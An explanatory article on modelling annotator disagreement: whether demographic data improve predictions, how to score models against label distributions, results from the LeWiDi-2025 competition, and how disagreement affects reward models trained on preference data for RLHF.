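Jury learning and the system by Fleisig and colleagues both use demographic data to predict ratings. This risks the ecological fallacy of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, give the example that White annotators may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, though many White annotators are not.

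Even a large difference between groups may do little to improve predictions about individuals. In the example at the start of this section, a model without group information does best by predicting "not toxic" for everyone, which is right for 65% of annotators. A model with group information does best by predicting "toxic" for members of the small group and "not toxic" for the rest, which is right for 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 71%. The groups differ by 50 percentage points, but using group information improves accuracy by only six. If 45% of the small group and 30% of the large one chose "toxic", the best prediction would be "not toxic" for both, and group information would not change any predictions.

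Annotation data show the same pattern. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that Black annotators' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White annotators. If a White annotator has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator has an 85% chance, but the two chances are almost the same when the White annotator's is 99%. The paper attributes 92% of the variation in labels to the tweets themselves, leaving 8% for demographics and unexplained variation.

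### Whether demographic data improve predictions

Fleisig and colleagues report some of the clearest gains from information about annotators. The table shows the error in predicting individual ratings.

| Information added to the text | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Annotator ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

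*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains. Its model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. For each text and annotator, it selects two or three experts, based partly on the annotator's demographics, so that different experts can learn how different groups judge.

Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with other models on five datasets. On toxicity, it had the lowest error for every demographic category. It also did well on offensive comments and on doctors' communication, which annotators rated while imagining they were the patient. On politeness, it at best matched the leading models. On chatbot safety, where demographics had the weakest link with ratings, a fine-tuned language model did better. These comparisons do not isolate the value of demographics, because DEM-MoE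 also used an embedding of each annotator and had a different architecture from the other models.

Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 study tested demographics more directly, using 5,002 annotators from the toxicity data. The researchers started with a model that had a separate output layer for each annotator, then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation, testing one trait at a time. As a control, they randomly shuffled annotators among the groups. Macro-F1 on women's labels was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group. But the model had already learned from most of each annotator's labels, which averaged 22 per person, so the study shows only that demographics add little when a model already has examples of how someone labels.

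Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on five tasks with 2,614 annotators in total. For annotators in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions on every task. Adding each annotator's ID instead improved them much more, and adding both was no better than the ID alone. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement.

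To explain the difference, the researchers compared annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with annotators whose combination was common. Demographics mainly helped with the annotators whose combination was unique. The model had apparently learned to recognise individual annotators by their profiles, and little about how their traits related to their labels.

This may explain part of the gains in other studies. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full profile identified an annotator almost as well as a name would. Fleisig and colleagues numbered these profiles and used the numbers as "annotator IDs", and they suggest that the language model could make little use of arbitrary numbers. Gordon and colleagues' version without IDs still used seven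 traits. Xu and colleagues count about 2,500 combinations of six traits among some 17,000 annotators in the same dataset, or about seven people per combination.

But identifying individual annotators probably does not explain all of the gain. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a model that was given only each person's race, the kinds of social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Its error was 0.79, the same as with full demographics, although an average of 31 annotators shared each combination. Some combinations were much rarer, so the model may still have identified a few people. Giving the model race alone left the error at 0.88, which suggests that annotators' attitudes and social media use contributed much of the gain.

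Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help*, looked for conditions that might reconcile these findings. They split a hate speech dataset into training and test data in 1,400 random ways, with no comment or annotator in both, and trained classifiers with and without demographics. Demographics helped more when annotators disagreed little in the training data (a correlation of −0.32) and a lot in the test data (0.26). Demographics also helped more when the training set was larger and when the test annotators' combinations of traits had appeared in training. When the researchers removed the "unclear" label, the amount of disagreement in the test data no longer mattered.

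The gain also depended on the model. On one favourable split, adding demographics raised ROC AUC from 64.7% to 66.0% for one design, but only from 78.0% to 78.2% for another. Cai and Zafarani attribute the difference to how each design uses demographics. The second design also made much better predictions from the text alone, so it may have had less room to improve. Shuffling the demographics lowered the first design's score to 64.5%, so its gain came from a real link between traits and labels.

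Their own model makes a prediction from the text and uses demographics to adjust it:

final scores = text scores + α × demographic adjustment

The factor α is close to 0 when the text model is confident and rises towards 1 as the model becomes unsure. This raised ROC AUC by 0.2 or 0.3 points on the hate speech dataset with new annotators, depending on the language model, and by 2.3 or 4.2 points on a smaller dataset of offensive comments. Demographics can therefore help with borderline comments, but a project should compare a model that uses them with both a text-only model and one that uses annotator IDs. Shuffling the demographics among annotators is another useful check.

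### Whose views should count

Even if demographics don't improve predictions, a project may need them to decide who sits on a panel. A model given each annotator's ID can predict their ratings without their gender, but a project that wants six women on its panel needs to know which annotators are women. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues argue that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree.

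The same paper places labelling tasks on a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven". Medical questions need trained annotators, while a community setting its own norms should listen to all its members. The paper counts lived experience as a form of expertise, which supports giving targeted groups more weight. That argument is strongest when group members know something that others miss, such as the meaning of a coded insult, and weaker when everyone understands the comment but disagrees about how much offence a website should allow. In that case, people outside the group can reasonably ask why their view should get a ninth of the weight of someone else's.

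Counting every annotator equally is also a choice, and it favours whichever group the project recruited most. Xu and Jurgens find that fairness evaluations in this field are mostly descriptive. These evaluations can show that a model predicts one group's labels worse than another's, but not how much weight either group should have.

Any panel also raises the question of who should have the right to choose it. In Gordon and colleagues' study, 13 of the 16 moderators said they aimed for diversity or equal representation, and 10 gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. One gave fewer seats to groups that might harm minorities. Somebody with other aims could use the same tool to exclude the people a comment attacks. Fleisig and colleagues warned in 2023 that even a well-meaning person may not recognise whom a comment targets, or may pick a panel that confirms their own view.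 Automating the choice gives control over the panel to whoever builds the system and decides which groups it can recognise.

Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the make-up of the panel and letting outsiders test how other panels would decide. They also warn that a company could use a panel to avoid taking a position or accepting blame. They acknowledge that the comparison with a court is loose. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, whereas these annotators never meet, and a model predicts their votes on comments they have not read.

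Predicting votes by group can also turn into stereotyping. The predictions for a small group's jury seats may depend on very few annotators. Only 23 of the 5,002 annotators in Orlikowski and colleagues' toxicity sample identified as non-binary, yet the moderators greatly increased that group's share of seats. Jury learning reduces the danger by predicting individuals' votes and showing how much members of a group differ. Fleisig and colleagues' system also predicts the variance of ratings within the targeted group, and they suggest taking extra care where its members disagree. They warn that predicting a group's opinions instead of recruiting its members can become tokenism. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that simulated ratings can reduce people to their demographic traits.

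A platform could instead publish one standard and apply it to everyone. Two users who post the same insult should expect the same treatment, but panels chosen by each post's hashtags could remove one post and leave the other up. People can also look up which rule they broke in a written standard, while a list of panel seats shows them only whose predicted opinions counted against them. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* criticises majority labels on related grounds, because people find it hard to say where a boundary lies, or to contest it, when it emerges from combined opinions.

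As with prescriptive guidelines, though, the people who write the standard may overlook harms they have never experienced. A website could use predicted ratings to find comments that its rules allow but most of the targeted group would find toxic. If moderators agree that the rules missed something, the website can change them for everyone. Annotators' views then help shape the standard, and users can still read it before they post.

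Some services can avoid a shared decision by letting each user set their own filter. This works for hiding comments from one person's feed, but not for deleting comments from the website, which removes them for everyone. Personal settings also need limits, since a system that adapts to each user may reinforce misinformation the user already believes.

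## Scoring a model when the annotators disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment toxic. Accuracy against the majority label counts a model's prediction of 90% as correct but gives no credit for a prediction of 50%, because that doesn't pick the majority answer. Yet the 50% prediction is closer to the annotators' share, 10 points away rather than 30. Accuracy therefore doesn't reward a model for predicting that people will disagree about the comment.

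The usual check on a model's confidence has the same fault. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given a probability of 60% are correct about 60% of the time. Suppose annotators split 60–40 in favour of "toxic" on each of a hundred comments, and a model correctly gives "toxic" a probability of 60% each time. The majority label is "toxic" for all hundred, so the model scores as badly underconfident. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured this on ChaosNLI, the entailment dataset with 100 labels per item. Against majority labels, the calibration error was 0.04 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.10 for one trained on the share of annotators choosing each label. Against those shares, the errors were 0.09 and 0.03 respectively.

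### Distance from the annotators' shares

Cross-entropy against the annotators' shares, the training loss described earlier, can also serve as a score. Manhattan distance instead adds up the gaps between the model's probability for each answer, q(k), and the share of annotators who chose it, sₖ:

Manhattan distance = Σₖ |q(k) − sₖ|

It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) also reports the soft Brier score, which squares each gap before adding them up and so penalises large gaps more. The table applies all three to the comment that 60% of annotators call toxic.

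| Predicted share | Picks the majority answer? | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Soft Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | yes | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | no | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 90% | yes | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 30% | no | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Cross-entropy is hard to interpret because a perfect prediction does not score zero when annotators disagree. The perfect prediction here scores 0.67, which is worse than the 0.65 a model gets on a unanimous comment when it gives the right answer a probability of only 52%. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), which describes a competition that used cross-entropy as its main score, notes that the lowest possible value differs between datasets. Subtracting that value gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Cross-entropy also gives different scores to misses of the same size, as the last two rows show,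 and becomes infinite if a model gives a probability of zero to an answer that an annotator chose.

Rizzi and colleagues compared such scores in 2024 and, according to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and judged Manhattan and Euclidean distance more suitable for yes-or-no tasks. They also warned that the scores they examined may not allow fair comparisons when there are more than two possible answers.

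When items have few labels, Manhattan distance can reward a model for ignoring a small minority. Suppose 10% of people find a comment toxic and five randomly chosen people label it. All five will call it harmless 59% of the time. A model that predicts 0% has an expected distance of 0.20, while a model that predicts the true 10% does worse, at 0.24. Cross-entropy and the soft Brier score avoid this because predicting the true share gives the best result on average, however few people label each item.

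On a rating scale, the size of a miss matters too. Leonardelli and colleagues give the example of a reply, "hi", that four people rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6. Two chose 1, one chose 2 and one chose 3. Suppose one model predicts the right shares except that it moves the last quarter from 3 to 2, and another moves it from 3 to 6. Both have a Manhattan distance of 0.5. Wasserstein distance multiplies each share by the number of steps it has to move to match the annotators' ratings, so the models score 0.25 and 0.75. It can be calculated from running totals:

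Wasserstein distance = Σₖ |Q(k) − S(k)|

Here Q(k) and S(k) are the predicted and actual shares of ratings at or below k. The maximum score is 5 on a six-point scale and 10 on an eleven-point scale, so scores from different scales are not comparable.

### Whether a model knows which items divide people

A model can get a small distance on divided items without distinguishing them from items where annotators agree. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model predicting about 50% everywhere scores well on divided items, because the annotators' shares are also near 50%. In the four-comment example, such a model has a distance of only 0.2 on comments 2 and 3, but 1.0 on comments 1 and 4, where everyone agreed.

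Variance correlation tests whether a model's predictions distinguish these items. It is the correlation, across items, between the variance calculated from the model's predictions and the variance among annotators. For a yes-or-no question with a share p of "yes" answers, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest for an even split. The model that always predicts 50% has the same variance for every item, so it cannot rank items by disagreement.

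But opposite predictions can have the same variance. If 20% of annotators call a comment toxic and the model predicts 80%, both variances are 0.16. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, therefore pair variance correlation with distributional alignment, the average of |p − p̂|, where p̂ is the predicted share. Despite its name, lower is better, and for two answers it is half the Manhattan distance. They give pairs of items on which one score misses what the other catches:

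| Actual shares | Predicted shares | Average gap | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50% | 10%, 20% | 0.30 | 1 |
| 33%, 40% | 40%, 33% | 0.07 | −1 |
| 33%, 40% | 15%, 40% | 0.09 | 1 |

In the top row, the model puts the two items in the right order but badly underestimates how many people said yes. In the middle row, its predicted shares are close, but it picks the wrong item as the more divisive. With only two items, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so real tests need many more items.

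Kohli's experiments show the same gap in practice. Label smoothing, a low-cost substitute for collecting many labels, takes the majority label and moves some probability to the other answers, using the same amount for every item. The best setting reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators' shares from 0.23 to 0.18, and training on real shares reduced it to 0.14. Kohli also correlated the entropy of the predictions, another measure of how divided they are, with the entropy of the annotators' labels. That correlation was 0.49 with majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 with real shares. Smoothing made the model less confident on every item, which brought its predictions closer to the annotators' shares on average but didn't help it learn which items they disagreed on.

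Even models trained to predict disagreement rank items by it only moderately well. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45 on three datasets. The predictions clustered in the middle of the range, so the models underestimated disagreement on the most disputed items. Models that predicted the full distribution of ratings often did better than models that predicted the variance directly.

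### Errors for individual annotators

The simplest score for a model that predicts each person's label is the error rate, the proportion of individual labels it gets wrong. On a rating scale, the average distance between the predicted and chosen ratings, divided by the range of the scale, is more informative. Predicting 1 when someone chose 3 on a six-point scale is an error of 2/5, or 40%.

An overall error rate can hide whose labels a model gets wrong. In the four-comment example, always predicting the majority label gives an error rate of 20%, but all the errors are on labels from annotators 4 and 5. Another model could make one mistake for each of four annotators and also score 20%. Projects should therefore calculate the error for each annotator and compare the results for those who usually agree with the others and those who usually don't. Lowmanstone and colleagues did this for 15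 algorithms on 46 datasets and found that predictions were worse for dissenters.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi (Learning with Disagreements) is a series of competitions on data that keeps annotators' separate labels. The 2025 edition had two tasks: predicting the share of annotators who gave each answer (Task A) and predicting the label that each named annotator gave (Task B). Fifteen teams submitted predictions, on up to four datasets.

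| Dataset | Items | Annotators in total | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 replies to described situations | 872 | 1 to 6 |
| Irony | 18,778 social media replies in nine languages | 506 | yes or no |
| Paraphrases | 500 pairs of questions | 4 | −5 to 5 |
| Entailment (VariErr NLI) | 500 pairs of statements | 4 | one or more of three |

The organisers scored Task A by Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrases, which use rating scales, and by Manhattan distance for irony and entailment. For Task B, they used the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, as a percentage of the scale, for sarcasm and paraphrases, and the error rate for irony and entailment. Because entailment items could have several labels, they scored each possible label separately and averaged the results. The baseline in the next table always gives the most frequent answer in the training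 data (for Task A, the most frequent set of label shares).

| Dataset | Task A: baseline | Task A: best system | Task B: baseline | Task B: best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.17 | 0.75 (Opt-ICL) | 23.9% | 15.6% (Opt-ICL) |
| Irony | 0.52 | 0.42 (Opt-ICL) | 31.6% | 28.9% (Opt-ICL) |
| Paraphrases | 3.23 | 0.98 (twinhter) | 36.2% | 8.0% (twinhter) |
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.23 (twinhter) | 34.5% | 12.4% (twinhter) |

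Opt-ICL won both tasks overall. Its developers trained a large language model on more than 40 other datasets rich in disagreement, then fine-tuned it on each competition dataset. The system predicts an annotator's label through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains as many of the annotator's past labels as will fit, followed by the new item. When the team removed parts of the system, they found that the annotator's own examples greatly improved results on every dataset, while demographics made almost no difference. Training on the other datasets helped only on irony.

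DeMeVa, which came second in both tasks, also gave language models an annotator's past labels, but only ten. Its team found that choosing examples to cover the different labels an annotator had used gave more consistent results than choosing them at random or by similarity to the new item.

In third place, twinhter trained a much smaller BERT-type model on pairs of a text and an annotator, with the annotator's background where available. It beat the large language models on Task B for the two small datasets. The same four people labelled every item there, which gives a model hundreds of examples from each. They also wrote an explanation for each label, and all three leading systems used these explanations, so the large gains may not carry over to projects that collect only labels. The explanation may also reveal the label if a system receives it as input when predicting that same label.

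All three leading systems predicted individuals' labels and combined them to get the shares for Task A, but other methods also did well. On irony, PromotionGo statistically tied with Opt-ICL on Task A (0.43 against 0.42) without predicting individuals' labels. Its team trained several copies of a multilingual model on translated and reworded posts, using Manhattan distance itself as the training loss, and averaged their predictions. On entailment, the team Uncertain Mis(Takes) tied for first on Task A. It had a language model write 128 explanations for each item, grouped them by meaning and used the spread across groups as a sign of ambiguity.

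Demographics helped more with some of the smaller models. The McMaster team gave a RoBERTa model each annotator's age, gender, nationality and other traits, and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most. NLP-ResTeam found that a summary of how an annotator labels often worked better than the annotator's demographics. Demographics added very little on the sarcasm data, perhaps partly because those data record only age and gender, with some values missing.

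The Task B results on irony are the most discouraging, because this dataset is the closest to ordinary crowdsourced data, with hundreds of annotators and typically about five labels per item. Opt-ICL reduced the error rate by only 2.7 points, and no other system did significantly better than always giving the most frequent answer. Only four systems beat this baseline in the overall Task B ranking, although teams that skipped a dataset received the score of random guessing for it.

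Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so a system could always look up that person's earlier labels. The competition therefore did not test predictions for new annotators.

### Separating annotators from users

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) presents PersEval, a testing framework that takes training labels from annotators and test labels from different people, called users. The model receives either a user's traits, such as age or nationality, or only an ID. An ID alone gives no information about a new user, so in that case the model also receives a few of the user's labels, either during training or in the prompt after training. The framework reports F1 over all labels, and also averaged by user, by text and by trait.

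Lo and colleagues tested RoBERTa on five datasets. The table gives F1 over all labels. The test texts were new to the model, and so were the test users, except that in the last two columns the model had seen a few of those users' labels.

| Dataset | Text only | With traits | With traits and a few labels | With ID and a few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 55.5 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| Abusive language about Brexit | 56.7 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 51.2 |
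| Hate speech | 68.8 | 69.1 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Offensive tweets | 66.5 | no traits recorded | no traits recorded | 66.5 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 34.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

Information about annotators clearly helped only on DICES. On irony and Brexit, the text-only model did best. The Brexit dataset has only six annotators, so the model had very few people to learn from about how traits relate to labels.

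Including five of a user's own labels in the prompt was more useful for Llama 3.1, which the researchers did not fine-tune. It raised the model's F1 on every dataset except Brexit, for example from 55.6 to 61.3 on offensive tweets. Asking the model to answer as a person with the user's demographic traits was less reliable. It lowered F1 from 52.9 to 48.4 on irony and from 59.3 to 51.5 on hate speech, although Lo and colleagues write that demographics consistently help. As in LeWiDi, a person's past labels helped more than their demographics.

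PersEval also shows why a test should separate texts as well as people. In a second version, the training data could include the test texts as long as other people had labelled them. The text-only model's score on DICES then rose from 34.0 to 44.0, a larger gain than any information about users had produced. Some of the rise may come from having more training data, but a model that has seen other people's labels for a conversation has an advantage that it won't have on a new one.

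### How few labels limit a score

Even a perfect model scores poorly on a test set with few labels per item, because of the sampling errors described earlier. The table shows the expected Manhattan distance of a model that correctly predicts that 40% of people would call a comment toxic.

| Annotators per comment | Expected distance of a perfect prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.17 |
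| 100 | 0.08 |

With five annotators, the figure ranges from 0.24 when the true share is 10% to 0.38 when it is 50%. Much of Opt-ICL's winning distance of 0.42 on irony could therefore be sampling error that no model can remove. The amount depends on how many of the replies really divide people.

Having few labels per item distorts rankings of items by disagreement even more. Kohli drew small samples of each item's labels in ChaosNLI and correlated their entropy with the entropy of all 100 labels. The correlation was 0.44 with three labels per item, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with 20. A model that predicted exactly how 100 people would split would therefore achieve a correlation of only 0.44 on a test set with three labels per item. For the same reason, the correlations of 0.3 to 0.45 reported above may be stronger than they look, though those datasets use graded ratings, so the limit will differ.

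The number of labels needed per item for training also depends on which score is used. In Kohli's experiment, training on the label shares from 100 annotators instead of majority labels reduced divergence from the annotators' shares and improved the ranking of items. Three labels per item gave 81% of the improvement in divergence but only 51% of the improvement in ranking. Ten labels gave 91% and 74%, and 50 labels gave 98% of both. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) also found that the shares from 15 or 20 people were close to those from about 1,000.

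When the same people label the training and test data, a model can also score well by learning their peculiarities rather than how people label in general. Kohli therefore repeated the test, training on labels from 80 of the 100 annotators and scoring against labels from the other 20. The entropy correlation for training on shares fell from 0.64 to 0.58, but label smoothing still did much worse, at 0.42 or less.

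### Estimating the best possible score

People often treat the agreement between annotators as the highest score that a model could reach, but a model can exceed it. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, two random people agree on it 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that always answers "toxic" matches 60% of them. The lowest possible error on one item, for a model that does not know who is labelling, is

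1 − (the largest share of annotators who chose any one answer)

and the limit for a dataset is the average over its items. In the four-comment example, it is (0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 4 = 20%. A multi-annotator model can do better.

The formula requires the true shares, but small samples make people look more united than they are. When the true split is 60–40, three annotators are unanimous 28% of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the estimated limit averages 24% instead of 40%. A researcher would mistake some unavoidable errors for ones a better model could remove. Careless labels make people look more divided, which raises the estimated limit.

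Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much these problems matter on GoEmotions, which has an average of 3.4 labels per post. A standard classifier that sorted posts into seven categories got 38.8% of individual labels wrong. The estimated lowest possible error was 25.8% when calculated from the raw shares and 39.1% with a method that corrects for small samples, so the classifier looked either 13 points short of the limit or already at it. Another estimate, which tried to remove careless labels with an approach similar to the disagreement deconvolution but did not correct for small samples, was 19.7%.

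Inoshita also divided each post's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the limit and the other to score the classifier. Using the same labels for both fits the limit to random variation in those labels, which can make a model seem better than any human-based limit should allow. With separate groups, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no text-only model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The only claim that held under every method and setting was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. Estimates for offensive language and irony also varied widely, so a project should report a range for the best possible score instead of one figure.

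More labels per item narrow the range of estimates. The highest and lowest were about ten points apart on GoEmotions with four categories, and about five points apart on another emotion dataset with 8.5 labels per item. A project that can afford a second panel can measure the limit more directly by scoring one panel's label shares against the other's, as Nie and colleagues did for ChaosNLI.

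## Preference data for language models

Developers of language models collect much of their human feedback as choices. A person reads a request and two answers to it, then picks the better answer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score called a reward. They then train the language model to write answers with high rewards, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, so these choices are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are.

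### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to lower the cross-entropy loss on the recorded choices.

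Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. If the training data contain every annotator's choice, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is also 60%, as with any soft label. The difference between the two answers' rewards is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. If the data contain only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.51 at a difference of 0.41 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that reward models trained on majority labels produce larger differences than models trained on the share of annotators who preferred each answer.

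The next stage of training can magnify even a small difference. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(difference / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model was equally likely to write either answer, a difference of 0.41 makes it write A 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% when β is 0.1.

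A reward difference of 0.41 between answers A and B can mean that everyone mildly prefers A and chooses it 60% of the time, or that 60% of people strongly prefer A while 40% strongly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same rewards in both cases. But a chatbot that always gives answer A disappoints hardly anyone if everyone's preference is mild, whereas it fails 40% of its users if people are sharply split.

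### How often preferences diverge, and over what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets for which they had every annotator's judgement. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a person's scores for two answers as that person's preference.

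A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. Preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. One dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge, so asking more people about each pair would raise these figures.

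The researchers then examined 50 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes. A pair could have several causes, and the table lists the main ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
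| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. When another person asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other imitated its command line.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual taste, not from annotators' mistakes. Their classification supports this only moderately well, since the three researchers who assigned the causes agreed with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A difference in the answers' length can also explain a disagreement without showing that either annotator has a lasting preference for long or short answers.

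### What a single reward converges to

A reward model's input usually includes the request and the answer but not who made the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that if annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often and the data are unlimited, the Bradley–Terry rewards rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a person prefers it to another answer.

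Borda count can disagree with the majority. If 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B. That may be a good outcome, since B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 40%. But without C, A would have won. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers people compared them with.

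Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are wealthier and each gains 1 point when the answer omits the grant, while each of the others gains 20 points when the answer includes it. Including the grant brings an average benefit of 4 points, compared with 0.8 for omitting it. But 80% of users choose the answer that omits it, so the reward learned from their choices is higher for that answer.

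Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no training method can always identify the answer with the higher average benefit from people's choices alone, even with unlimited comparisons, because a choice records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. The reward ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's views vary independently and in the same way for every answer. The two rankings differ in cases like the Pell Grant, where one answer matters enormously to a few people. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, since it would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

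### Predicting a range of rewards

A distributional reward model predicts how rewards for an answer would vary from person to person. The simplest version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues tested, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and assumes that people's rewards follow a normal distribution. The probability that someone prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

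where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choices alone still do not separate mild agreement from a sharp split. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also used the strength of each preference. Their model treats a reward difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The table applies these cut-offs to two pairs of answers. In both pairs, 60% of people give A the higher reward, but the mean and standard deviation of the difference are five times as large for the second pair.

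| | Mild agreement (mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.8) | Sharp split (mean 1, standard deviation 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 5% | 45% |
| A slightly better | 30% | 10% |
| Tie | 46% | 10% |
| B slightly better | 17% | 9% |
| B significantly better | 2% | 27% |

With these labels, the model can learn which pairs annotators disagree on. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested each on 500 new pairs per dataset. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher reward to the answer an annotator preferred. ROC AUC measures how well the model detected pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, and guessing would score 0.5.

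| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: ROC AUC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, choices only | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, with strength | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Full distribution of 1–5 ratings | not applicable | not applicable | 66% | 0.65 |

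The Bradley–Terry models detected pairs that divided annotators no better than chance, even when trained on every label. The researchers treated a small reward difference as a sign of disagreement, but it can also mean that the answers are equally good. Training on all the MultiPref labels made the model less confident in general. The average probability it gave its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

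The distributional models that used the strength of preferences or the full ratings did better, with little or no loss of accuracy. A score of 0.65 is still modest. A model with that score could help a project choose which pairs to show to more annotators, but it can't replace those annotators' judgments.

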